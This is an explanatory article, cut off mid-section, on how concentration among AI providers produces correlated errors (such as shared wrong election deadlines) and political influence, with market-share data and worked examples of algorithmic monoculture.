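# Concentration of AI provision: correlated errors and political influence

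## What concentrated AI provision is and what is feared from it

AI provision is concentrated when a small number of companies supply the AI models that very large populations consult for information, advice and decisions. One concern is that many people and institutions may make the same mistake at once because they all consulted what is in effect one source. Another is that the suppliers may gain political influence through the answers their systems give, through their spending, or because others can no longer do without them.

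A *model* is a very large set of numbers, set during training, that a computer uses to turn input text into output text. A *provider* is a company that trains or operates a model and offers it to others. An *assistant* is a product through which people converse with a model, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. An assistant that also acts for its user, for instance by buying, booking or writing emails, is a *personal agent*. The names "Gemini" and "Claude" each refer both to a family of models and to the assistant that runs on it.

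A fault in a model can reach the public through every product that uses the model, unless the product's maker adds something to catch it. In January 2024 a group of researchers, journalists and election officials put common voting questions to five models, and Meta's Llama 2 answered that Californians could vote by text message, which is legal nowhere in the United States. According to the CBS News report *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says*, Meta objected that Llama 2 was a model for developers, and that its own assistant, Meta AI, mostly sent people to official sources when the company tried the same questions. That was a fair point about Meta AI, but Llama 2 also ran inside chatbots open to anyone, including Perplexity Labs and Poe, as the researchers noted in a Los Angeles Times article, *AI doesn't have all the answers* (2024).

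One model can serve a very large number of people because it is easy to copy. The provider runs many identical copies in data centres, so a question typed into a phone goes to the same model as a query from a bank's software. Other businesses send their queries through an application programming interface (API), a connection between programs, and can sell the result under their own name. Products built on the same model differ in the material that accompanies each question: the standing instructions written by the product's maker, any record of earlier conversations, and the web pages that a search brings in. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) cites Pew Research Center survey figures showing that about 44% of American adults use ChatGPT and 60% read the AI summaries that appear above search results.

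### Companies, models and components

Supply can concentrate at three levels, and a count at one of them is a poor guide to the others.

At the company level, a few providers may account for most of the use or revenue in a market. This is what competition authorities measure as market concentration.

A few models may sit behind many products. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a test of "seven major chatbots" by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Three of the seven (AI Mode, AI Overviews and Gemini) belong to Google, so a voter who checked one of them against another would still have been relying on the same company. A similar case occurred in October 2026, when a fabricated allegation against a Senate candidate circulated online. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports that Google's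 AI Overview, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated it to testers from NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation. Concentration also speeds up the correction of errors, at least when someone notices them. When AFP tried again after fact-checkers had debunked the story, the tools cited the fact-checkers.

Many models may be built from the same training data, methods and architectures. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes today's models as products of overlapping data, nearly identical architectures and shared methods for the later stages of training. Developers also train models on the outputs of other models, a practice called distillation, and many models are distilled from the same few leading ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that forecasting models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tended to make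 errors on the same questions. It suggests much the same causes, including common web text, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture, but does not test them against one another.

Chips and data centres are components too. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These shares matter for a different reason than shared data does. Two models that run on the same kind of chip need not give the same answers, but a company that can withhold chips or computing time has power over everyone who needs them.

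The number of brands is therefore weak evidence that their models offer independent opinions. According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), a count of providers, or even of model families, may overstate how much variety a set of models contains. For many tasks, though, developers could build several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, according to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), but standard training often fails to produce this variety unless someone deliberately aims for it.

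### One question, six companies

Many options at one level can hide sameness at another, as a question about voting rules shows. In June 2026, for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue study *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek about election procedures in ten US states, in English and Spanish, with web search on. One question concerned mail ballots in Arizona. If officials there cannot match the signature on a ballot envelope to the one on file, the voter has a few days after the election to confirm it, or the ballot does not count.

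Every model except Google's gave an outdated deadline of five business days. A temporary law had changed the limit to five calendar days for elections from 2024 to 2026. For the election of Tuesday 3 November 2026, the correct deadline was Sunday 8 November, but a voter relying on the old rule would have thought it was Tuesday 10 November. A voter who checked with a second and third assistant could easily have become more confident of the wrong date. The models did even worse on a Pennsylvania question, where all six said, in at least one of the two languages, that officials could reject a mail ballot merely because the voter had misdated the envelope or left it undated. A 2025 court ruling no longer allowed this.

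The six companies compete with one another and each trains its own model, but the models seem to have had the same information available to them. In Arizona, no model gave accurate and complete answers to more than 70% of the questions, and the best and worst were only 23 percentage points apart. De la Fuente and her co-authors read this as a sign that all the models had trouble finding current information. In Ohio, accuracy ranged from 30% to 83%, which they attribute to differences in the models' abilities. This is a sensible inference from the pattern of scores, but nobody traced the individual errors to their source.

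Arizona is a good illustration of a shared error but no basis for estimating how common shared errors are. Across all the ordinary voter questions in English in the same study, OpenAI's model answered 89% accurately and completely and Meta's 61%, so the choice of assistant made a real difference. It also mattered in the October results that NPR reported, where accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question, and Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors. Anthropic replied that tests through an API may miss some of Claude's safeguards, but the researchers said that they had compared the API with the web version and found similar results. States United found no factual errors in its second round of tests, in January and February 2026, although that round covered only ChatGPT and Google's search AI, in three states, and many of the answers were incomplete. De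 la Fuente and colleagues ran each question only once per model and language, reached five of the six models through APIs, and picked their states partly because the rules there had recently changed.

### Monoculture and correlated errors

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the term *algorithmic monoculture* for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) widens the term to include systems that share components, such as datasets or models. In this wider sense, which suits AI assistants better, a monoculture exists when many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that behave alike. Its opposite is a *polyculture*, in which they rely on models or judgements that err independently.

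Market concentration can exist without monoculture, since one company could in principle offer a dozen models that fail on different questions. Monoculture could also arise among a dozen companies if each sold a relabelled copy of the same model.

*Correlated errors* are mistakes that different models, or the people who use them, tend to make on the same cases and in the same direction. Suppose two assistants each get one question in ten wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about one question in a hundred, and a user who consults both will usually notice an error because the answers differ. If they make the same errors on the same questions, both are wrong on one question in ten, and comparing them doesn't help. The definition includes direction because different wrong answers can still alert the user. CBS News reported that in the 2024 test, none of the five models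 correctly stated that Texas bars clothing with campaign logos at polling places. Five different wrong answers would at least have put the user on guard, whereas in Arizona the wrong answers matched.

To judge whether AI models agree too much, researchers need a *null model*, a statistical estimate of how much the models would agree if they were independent. Any agreement beyond that counts as evidence of monoculture. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that the verdict depends on which null model one picks, and on which models and questions one includes. In the Arizona deadline case, five failures out of six look suspicious under a simple null model that takes each model's overall error rate and treats every question as equally hard. With a null model that allows for difficulty, one would expect most models to get a recently changed rule wrong, so there would be much less to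 explain. This choice is central for researchers trying to establish why models agree, but it makes no difference to a voter who was given the wrong date.

### Slant, power and the two fears

An answer is an error when it conflicts with a fact, such as a statute that says five calendar days. On contested political questions there is often no such fact. *Slant* is a consistent lean in what a model says on those questions, whether or not anyone intended it. *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (The Star, 2026) reports a study by Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates models, in which the biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's leaned mainly right. Slant is different from going along with the user. When NPR posed as liberal and conservative voters and pressed five assistants for names, four of them listed candidates who matched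 the persona's politics. There may be good reasons to object to that, but it is not a consistent lean, because the lists changed with the person asking.

Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues argue in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* that even weak biases in widely used models could significantly shift the distribution of users' political beliefs. This is a conjecture based on the large number of users, and whether it holds depends on how much assistants change people's opinions.

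Stead and Hobbs, adapting the sociologist Max Weber, define *power* as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Power can be economic, political, military or epistemic, where epistemic power is control over what people know and believe. *Power concentration* is a state in which a few actors can secure the outcomes they favour, even when everyone else resists.

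These terms make the two fears fairly easy to tell apart. Correlated error needs no intention. No company wanted Arizona voters to miss a deadline, and none gained from it. Political influence works through slant, money or dependence, and it may be deliberate. A provider could tune its model's answers on a policy it cares about, or spend on elections and lobbying. Stead and Hobbs raise the possibility that a provider could also use governments' and industries' dependence on its systems to dictate terms or resist regulation.

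Dependence on a company's AI can give the company influence even when no one is trying to use it. Around 2 February 2026, partway through the States United study, Google's search AI largely stopped writing summaries in reply to election questions and returned only lists of links. Earlier, 55.6% of its summaries had mentioned the state's official election website, but none of the links-only replies did. The study offers no evidence of a political motive, and a list of links may be the more cautious design. Still, one company's decision changed what people saw when they asked how to vote.

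The two fears also call for different remedies, because correlated error depends mostly on how similar models and their components are, while political influence depends mostly on how few companies there are and who controls the chips and data centres. If a new provider enters the market with a model trained on the same web text and distilled from the same leading models, the established companies lose some of their political weight, but the public goes on making much the same mistakes. If a single dominant provider deliberately varies its models so that they fail on different questions, shared errors become rarer, but the company's hold on its customers is as strong as before.

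Political slant in models resembles both correlated error and political influence. It can arise unintentionally from training data, and if most models share it, it spreads as a correlated error does. It still belongs with political influence, because it bears on questions that citizens are supposed to settle for themselves, and because a provider that learns of a slant and leaves it in place has chosen to keep it.

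### Where the ideas came from

The word monoculture comes from farming, where a single pathogen can destroy a region's harvest if every field holds the same crop. Computer security researchers borrowed the comparison for networks of identical machines. Legal scholars then applied it to finance, and Kleinberg and Raghavan quote two of them, Citron and Pasquale, on how lenders' converging methods of assessing credit failed together when economic conditions changed. Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 paper extended the idea beyond sudden shocks by proving that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even in normal times. The following year, Bommasani and colleagues asked whether systems with shared components fail the same individuals everywhere, and later researchers asked the same about language models. The idea has critics, including Raghavan himself. In *Algorithmic Monoculture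 and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that a quick analogy with agriculture proves little and that several familiar objections to monoculture fail. The writing on AI and political power draws instead on Weber's sociology and democratic theory. Summerfield and colleagues warned in 2024 that the wealth from AI could collect in a few multinational corporations, and that corporations could end up making critical choices about society in place of democratic governments. More recent work, such as 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, considers the extreme case, in which almost everyone has lost any meaningful say.

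## How few suppliers provide most AI assistance

In May 2026, ChatGPT had about 1.11 billion monthly users in the 25 markets that the research firm Sensor Tower covers, Google's Gemini had 662 million and Anthropic's Claude had 245 million. According to Business Standard's *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground*, Sensor Tower put ChatGPT's share of the assistant market at 46.4%, Gemini's at 27.7% and Claude's at 10.3%, so three companies held about 84%. Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Meta AI and Microsoft's Copilot each had between 1.6% and 3.3%.

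The three large shares match each product's users divided by the sum of all products' users. This suggests that Sensor Tower double-counts people who use both ChatGPT and Gemini.

### Users, visits and sessions

Other ways of counting give quite different results. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 US adults, in which 44% said they used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok and 6% Claude. The figures for Copilot and Meta AI are far higher than Sensor Tower's, likely in part because many people use them inside Microsoft Office or WhatsApp, which a count of separate apps would miss. The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping* reports that Copilot had only 1.1% of web traffic in February 2026 but probably has a much larger share among businesses.

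Firms that track apps and websites also disagree about ChatGPT's share of use. *New Data* (Kantrowitz, 2026) uses figures from the analytics company Apptopia for people in the United States who open a chatbot app on a given day. ChatGPT's share of them fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* covers website visits, and ChatGPT's share of those fell from about 76% in June 2025 to roughly 53% in May 2026. The marketing firm Graphite, which counted website and app sessions together, estimated that ChatGPT had 61 billion of the 76 billion sessions across six chatbots in September 2026, and that no rival reached 10% (EconoTimes, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*, 2026).

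| Unit and month (2026) | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| US adults who report using it, February | 44% | 24% |
| Daily app users in the US, January | 45.3% | 25.1% |
| Monthly users in 25 markets, May | 46.4% | 27.7% |
| Website visits worldwide, May | about 53% | 27–28% |
| Website and app sessions, September | over 81% | under 10% |

The last two rows both draw on Similarweb's data. The main difference is that Graphite also includes mobile apps. *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*, an earlier Graphite study, estimated that AI use is four to five times as large as web-only reports suggest. The rows also cover different months, and Graphite leaves out Copilot and Meta AI. Even so, ChatGPT's users seem to open it far more often than users of rival assistants open theirs.

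Counting sessions is arguably better for assessing shared errors, because each session is another chance to receive the same wrong answer, but the number of people matters more for assessing political reach.

All five rows also leave out AI search summaries, which reach more American adults than chatbots do (60% versus 49% in Pew's survey). If most summaries come from Google, Google shows AI-written text to more American adults than OpenAI does.

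### An index of concentration

Economists measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100 squared), and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated.

In an invented market, four assistants have 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the users, so the index is 3,600 + 400 + 100 + 100 = 4,200. If the two largest assistants run on the same model, the index for assistants is still 4,200, but the models have shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, and the index for models is 6,400 + 100 + 100 = 6,600. In general, when products with shares *a* and *b* share a model, the index for models is higher by 2*ab*, which here is 2 × 60 × 20 = 2,400. A hidden link between two large products therefore raises the index far more than one between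 two small products.

Sensor Tower's shares for May 2026 give an index of about 3,065. In December 2024, ChatGPT had 65.3% and Gemini 18.2%, and those two alone contributed nearly 4,600, so the market has become considerably less concentrated but is still well above the guideline. Graphite's session data give a much higher index, because ChatGPT alone contributes more than 6,500.

These figures are for products. An index for models would be higher where two products share a model and lower where one product uses several. Neither index measures whether rival models fail on the same questions. In the Arizona case, where models from five different companies gave the same outdated deadline, the index would have overstated how independent voters' sources were.

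### What people ask assistants for

The most detailed evidence on use comes from a provider. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025), written mostly by people at OpenAI, used a language model to categorize messages from about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations without any person reading them. In mid-2025, about 29% of messages sought practical guidance, which includes tutoring, how-to advice, and questions about health and fitness. Over a year, requests for information had grown from 14% to 24% of messages, while help with writing had fallen from 36% to 24%.

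The researchers also sorted messages by what the user wanted. They classed 49% as "asking", meaning that the user sought information or advice to be better informed or make a better decision. Another 40% asked ChatGPT to produce something, and 11% only expressed a view or feeling. So about half of the messages to the most popular assistant sought answers in which an error could affect what the user believes or decides.

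The sample left out business accounts, people under 18, logged-out users, and users who had opted out of sharing their messages for training. The classification had no category for politics. It put news questions under a broad heading for specific information, along with questions about people and products.

A later report in OpenAI's series, *From asking to doing* (2026), says that ChatGPT has more than 1 billion users and that practical guidance, writing and information-seeking are still the most common uses. Asking remains the largest category outside work, while at work people more often want a finished piece of writing, code or analysis. The newest release, *Signals individual data* (2026), covers use up to September 2026 but still excludes company accounts and the coding tool Codex, so it probably understates business and technical use.

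Surveys cover some of what the message data miss. In Pew's February survey, 42% of US adults said they used chatbots to search for information, 20% for medical advice and 13% for news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people across its markets used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% called AI their main source. YouGov surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for the institute's full 2026 report. According to Press Gazette, chatbot use for news is not rising in the UK and the US.

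People who get news from chatbots tend to be those who already follow the news closely, so most of them have other sources to compare with an assistant's account. About 42% of them ask follow-up questions about a story, and a third ask whether a source is reliable. By answering a question about reliability, an assistant can affect how much someone trusts a newspaper without supplying the news itself. In 27 markets, about 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original story, so fewer than half of chatbot news users say they do so regularly.

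Use for elections is smaller still. In a Pew survey of 5,273 US adults from 12 to 18 October 2026, three weeks before the midterm elections, only 8% said they were using chatbots for election information. Van Green (2026) reports in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that most of these people had asked about candidates or issues. The low figure is evidence against the idea that voters already get their politics from a handful of assistants. But 8% is still about 20 million people, more than enough to matter in close races if the answers are wrong or slanted. The survey may also have missed some AI use, because it asked about chatbots, and a voter who reads an AI summary at the top of an ordinary search may not think of it as one.

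### Business use, cloud computing and chips

Business use is much harder to count. When a bank's software sends a query to a model through an API, no one visits a website or opens an app, so the trackers don't record it. The OECD's competition policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* acknowledges that data on market shares are difficult to obtain.

Consumer figures are a poor guide to business use. Chatterji and colleagues found that only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned programming, while Anthropic's researchers had put the figure at 33% of work-related conversations with Claude. Programmers also increasingly reach models through APIs and coding tools rather than ChatGPT. The Decoder, citing a separate study, describes Claude as much stronger among businesses than in web traffic, where its share was 3.3% in February 2026. The ranking of suppliers to business could therefore be quite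 different from the ranking of chatbots, and possibly no company leads both.

Further down, among chip and cloud suppliers, the shares are larger and seem to move less. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia has 83% of the AI chip market, which alone would give an index of nearly 6,900. The OECD cites older figures, for 2023, when Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the chips used for most AI work, and three companies had 74% of the cloud market. The two Nvidia percentages don't establish a decline, because the first covers AI chips of every kind and the second covers only graphics processors. The 74% is for all cloud computing, including ordinary websites and company databases.

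Chips look like the hardest layer to enter. A new manufacturer faces high fixed costs and years of development, and its potential customers have built their software around the chips they already own. The OECD adds that a high market share does not prove a competition problem, since much depends on how the companies behave.

Countries, like companies, can depend on AI suppliers. A country with little computing capacity or AI development of its own can benefit from foreign models, but the OECD warns that using them exposes it to price rises, disruptions, export controls and suppliers' decisions about who gets access.

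### Why supply concentrates

Training a leading model has a large upfront cost, which is the same however many people use the model. A hypothetical developer that spends $1 billion on training would have to recover $1 per user if it had a billion users, but $100 per user if it had 10 million. A developer with more users can therefore charge less or spend more on its next model. Each answer also uses computing power, so an AI model never becomes as cheap to supply as ordinary software, but a company that answers more questions can spread the cost of its data centres over more of them.

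Few companies can pay for this on their own. The five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, according to figures the OECD cites, and one forecast puts their 2026 spending at $660 billion. Not all of that is for AI, but it gives a rough idea of the spending a newcomer has to compete with. The OECD thinks high energy prices and supply disruptions could widen the gap, because firms that own their infrastructure can withstand them more easily than smaller rivals.

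An AI provider's lead can help it get further ahead. A provider with many users learns which answers people accept, correct or abandon, and can use that record to train a better model, which attracts more users. Good models can also speed up work on their successors, and a developer can reserve its best model for itself or for chosen partners. The OECD lists all of these as risks, citing Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra (2025) among others, but doesn't estimate how large the effects are. Distillation helps newcomers catch up, because training on the outputs of leading models gives them some of the benefit of those models' user data.

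Several providers also own products that people use every day. According to von Thun's *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, Google bundles Gemini with its search engine and Android phones, Meta bundles its Muse agent with WhatsApp and Instagram, and Microsoft bundles Copilot with Office. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) surveys how these companies tie their assistants to the rest of their business, and lists 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft ones. Some of the products give the assistant information about the user, while others steer people towards the company's own services.

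The user figures give the bundling argument mixed support. Bundling seems to help products people already like and do little for others. Gemini's share rose from 18.2% to 27.7% between December 2024 and May 2026, which is consistent with bundling working, though better models could also explain it. Despite Copilot's distribution advantages, the number of Americans using the Microsoft 365 Copilot app fell by 31% between June 2025 and May 2026, according to the marketing agency Salience, citing Similarweb. Claude, which has no phone, search engine or office suite behind it, grew from 60 million to 245 million monthly users in the five months to May 2026.

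### How secure the leaders are

The OECD finds that the leading AI models change often and that prices are falling, whereas high fixed costs alone would suggest stable leaders and rising prices. It tracks what it calls the AI economic frontier, the best performance available at each price. The number of developers with a model on this frontier rose from two to eight in three years, and a model usually stays there for only a few months. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of companies developing language models grew from 9 to 47, and prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80%.

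Bills can rise even as the price per unit of text falls, because an agent that works through a task in many steps uses far more text than a chatbot that answers once. The OECD still calls the market highly oligopolistic, and nearly all leading models come from the United States or China.

A competitive market for models also doesn't guarantee a competitive market for assistants. ChatGPT kept the most users while the technical lead repeatedly passed from one company to another. Most people who want a recipe or help with an email have little reason to switch each time another company's model scores higher on a benchmark.

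*Open-weight models* put further pressure on the leading providers. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. These models tend to trail the best closed ones by some months, so a provider that raised its prices steeply would risk losing customers to something nearly as good. The delay hardly matters for everyday advice, but it may matter a lot to a bank defending itself against attackers with the newest tools. The OECD worries that selective access to the most capable models could favour large incumbents in cybersecurity and finance.

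The OECD says open development lowers the cost of entry and reduces dependence on a few providers, but warns that common standards can also entrench whoever set them first. Anyone running a copy of an open-weight model still has to buy or rent chips and data centres. Few consumers use open-weight models directly. DeepSeek, which is known for such models, had 3.2% of the assistant market in Sensor Tower's count, although other companies' products may run copies of open-weight models that trackers would not detect.

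Switching between chatbots takes little more than opening another website, yet Kantrowitz reports that only 20% of chatbot users had at least two of the apps by the end of 2025, up from 5% two years earlier. Salience puts the number of users at 494 million for ChatGPT, 310 million for Gemini and 86 million for Claude, and finds that just 29 million people combine the three. Its total for ChatGPT is less than half of Sensor Tower's, so the exact numbers deserve little trust, but both sources suggest that most people stick with a single assistant.

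ChatGPT's share fell mainly because its rivals grew faster. Its user numbers still rose from 1.05 billion to 1.11 billion between December 2025 and May 2026. Many of the rivals' new users may never have used a chatbot before, or may have kept using ChatGPT as well, so the fall in share is not strong evidence that people are switching.

The possibility that users will leave may be enough to restrain a provider's prices, even if few do. It does not reduce shared errors, because people who stay with one assistant have no second answer to compare with the first.

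### The cost of leaving a personal agent

Personal agents could make switching providers much harder. An agent learns its user's preferences over months, connects to their bank, calendar and email, and may have arrangements with the shops they like. Someone who switches has to set all this up again with the next agent. Von Thun expects providers to rely on this inconvenience to keep customers as the models become interchangeable. Colville notes that all the main US providers released consumer agents in 2026, including OpenAI's dots, Anthropic's Duet and Google's Gemini Spark.

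Bundling would matter more for AI agents than it does for chatbots. A chatbot can answer a question about tax law without access to anything else, but an agent that can't open its user's calendar is not much use. A company that owns the calendar, the email account and the phone can connect its own agent to all of them and restrict what other agents may do. Users who wanted to switch agents might then have to switch email accounts too.

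So far this is a forecast. Von Thun and Colville both base their articles on a report they helped write for the Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against monopolies, so the articles amount to one opinion. Neither gives figures on how many people keep using an agent or stop, and most of these products are only months old. Von Thun himself describes the market as still competitive.

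Agents might make it easier to switch AI providers. An agent that can fill in forms and move files could, in principle, transfer its user's records to a competitor and set up the new accounts. The companies that hold the records decide whether to allow this, unless interoperability rules require them to.

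## Why shared errors do not cancel, and why people still choose the same model

Personal agents may one day lock people in, but a population can settle on one model without any lock-in, because each person picks the most accurate one. That choice is sensible for one person with one question, but it causes trouble when a group depends on its members making different mistakes, as committees, markets and electorates often do.

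### What averaging removes

Suppose *n* people each estimate the same quantity, such as next year's inflation rate. Each estimate contains a random error and is as likely to be too high as too low. Everyone's error has the same variance, *s*², which is the average of the squared error. The correlation *r* measures how closely any two people's errors move together, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical.

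To find the variance of the group's average, start with the sum of the errors. Its variance has *n* terms for the individual errors, each worth *s*², and *n*(*n* − 1) terms for the pairs (counting each pair in both orders), each worth *rs*². Taking the average means dividing the sum by *n*, which divides the variance by *n*²:

variance of the average = [*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*²] / *n*² = *s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

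When *r* is positive, one can treat each person's error as the sum of a common part, with variance *rs*², and a personal part, with variance (1 − *r*)*s*². Averaging divides the variance of the personal part by *n* but leaves the common part unchanged.

| Correlation *r* | Variance of the average of 100 estimates | Typical error, compared with one person's | Independent people who would do as well |
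|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01*s*² | 10% | 100 |
| 0.2 | 0.208*s*² | 46% | 4.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.802*s*² | 90% | 1.2 |

The last column is *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*], which can never exceed 1/*r*, so adding people hardly helps once the common part dominates. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that at a correlation of only 0.1, a committee of a thousand is equivalent to about ten independent members.

Error correlations of 0.2 and 0.8 are both plausible for AI models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average of 0.206 among ten models that judged other models' answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found 0.83 for rough numerical estimates, or 0.60 to 0.69 on measures less sensitive to extreme answers.

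The formula leaves out any constant bias. If everyone's estimates are a point too high on average, the group's estimate is too, whatever *n* and *r* are.

### Errors that arrive together

Correlation does not change how many mistakes people make in total. If 100 people answer a series of yes/no questions and each is wrong 10% of the time, the expected number of wrong answers per question is 10, whether or not they all asked the same assistant.

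Correlation does change the spread around 10. If *p* is each person's chance of being right, the variance of the number of wrong answers is *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*], a formula that *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies to teams of AI agents. With independent errors the standard deviation is 3, so on most questions between 4 and 16 people are wrong. With *r* = 0.2 the standard deviation is nearly 14. If all 100 people copy one model, they are all right on nine questions out of ten and all wrong on the other.

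Whether this bunching is worse depends on how the harm adds up. If a bad recipe spoils one dinner for each person who uses it, a hundred spoiled dinners on one evening are no worse than ten on each of ten evenings. But a bank can more easily survive ten customers withdrawing their savings because of a false rumour than all its customers doing so on the same day. Bunching occasionally helps. A task that fails unless all 100 people get it right would succeed 90% of the time if they copied one model, but only about once in 38,000 attempts if they worked independently.

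Correlated errors weaken majority votes much as they weaken averages. If 100 independent voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. With a correlation of 0.2 between voters, the approximation in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* gives about 67%.

The correlation alone doesn't determine how a very large vote will turn out, however. *Odds Law* proves that shared causes stop the majority's error rate from approaching zero as the group grows only if they sometimes make the typical voter more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose a group's members are each right 70% of the time overall. If they are right 80% of the time on half the questions and 60% on the others, the majority of a large enough group will be right almost always. If they are right 90% of the time on three-quarters of the questions and 10% on the rest, the majority will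 be wrong on a quarter of all questions however many people vote. Questions about a recently changed law, like the Arizona ballot deadline, could plausibly fall in that last quarter.

Agreement between assistants is much weaker evidence when they share a model. If five assistants, each right 80% of the time on yes/no questions, all give the same answer, the odds that it is right are 1,024 to 1 if their errors are independent, but only 4 to 1 if all five run on the same model.

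Independent advisers also disagree more often than one might expect. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, consider twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time. Their majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two advisers dissent on 61% of questions. So if twenty assistants hardly ever disagreed, either the questions must be easy or the assistants' errors must be related. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models were wrong on the same 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Users may not allow for this correlation. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which people often treated correlated signals as independent.

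### Better for each, worse for all

A model can make each member of a group more accurate and still make the group's decisions less accurate. If three doctors vote on a diagnosis, and each is right 80% of the time with independent errors, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they all switch to a model that is right 85% of the time, each doctor becomes more accurate, but all three now give the same answer, so the majority is right only 85% of the time.

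A hospital could notice that its doctors are repeating the model's errors and tell them to write down their own diagnosis before consulting it. No one can give a similar instruction to all the firms in a competitive market. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that such firms may all adopt a shared algorithm and end up worse off, even if they know exactly what is happening.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can observe it. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use an algorithm's ranking. The staffs make independent mistakes. The algorithm is more accurate than either staff, but if both firms use it, they get the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

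In an invented example, three candidates, A, B and C, are worth 2, 1 and 0 respectively. Rankings of them follow the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings. A ranking that puts *k* pairs of candidates in the wrong order has a probability proportional to *q*^*k*, so a lower *q* means greater accuracy. The staff have a *q* of 0.5 and the algorithm has a *q* of 0.46.

| Ranking | Pairs reversed | Staff | Algorithm |
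|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 38.1% | 41.0% |
| A, C, B | 1 | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| B, A, C | 1 | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| B, C, A | 2 | 9.5% | 8.7% |
| C, A, B | 2 | 9.5% | 8.7% |
| C, B, A | 3 | 4.8% | 4.0% |

Suppose both firms rely on staff. The firm that hires first gets A with probability 57.1%, B with 28.6% and C with 14.3%, an expected value of 1.429. What is left for the other firm depends on who has gone:

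- If A has gone, its staff prefer B to C two times out of three, which is worth 0.667.
- If B has gone, they prefer A to C 76.2% of the time, which is worth 1.524.
- If C has gone, they prefer A to B two times out of three, which is worth 1.667.

The average value of hiring second, weighted by how often each case happens, is 1.054. Each firm is equally likely to hire first or second, so its expected value is the average of 1.429 and 1.054, or 1.241.

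If both firms use the algorithm, hiring first is worth 1.472, which is better than before. The firm that hires second takes the second name on the same list, which is worth exactly 1 because A and C are equally likely to be in second place. Each firm therefore expects 1.236. The same method gives the results when only one firm uses the algorithm, and the table shows what a firm can expect in every case.

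| | Rival uses staff | Rival uses algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses staff | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm both when its rival doesn't use it (1.277 rather than 1.241) and when its rival does (1.236 rather than 1.229). So both firms adopt it and each gets 1.236, when each would have got 1.241 if neither had adopted it. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

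Switching to the algorithm makes the early hire better by 0.043 and the late hire worse by 0.054, because the late firm becomes less likely to correct the early firm's mistake. If the early firm wrongly hires B, a rival using its own staff then hires A, the best candidate, 76% of the time, while a rival using the same algorithmic ranking does so 68% of the time. The best candidate is left without a job 12.7% of the time when both firms use the algorithm and 11.6% when neither does.

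The two firms' combined value is highest, at 2.505, when only one uses the algorithm, compared with 2.483 when neither does and 2.472 when both do. But the other firm would then want to use it too.

### How general the trap is

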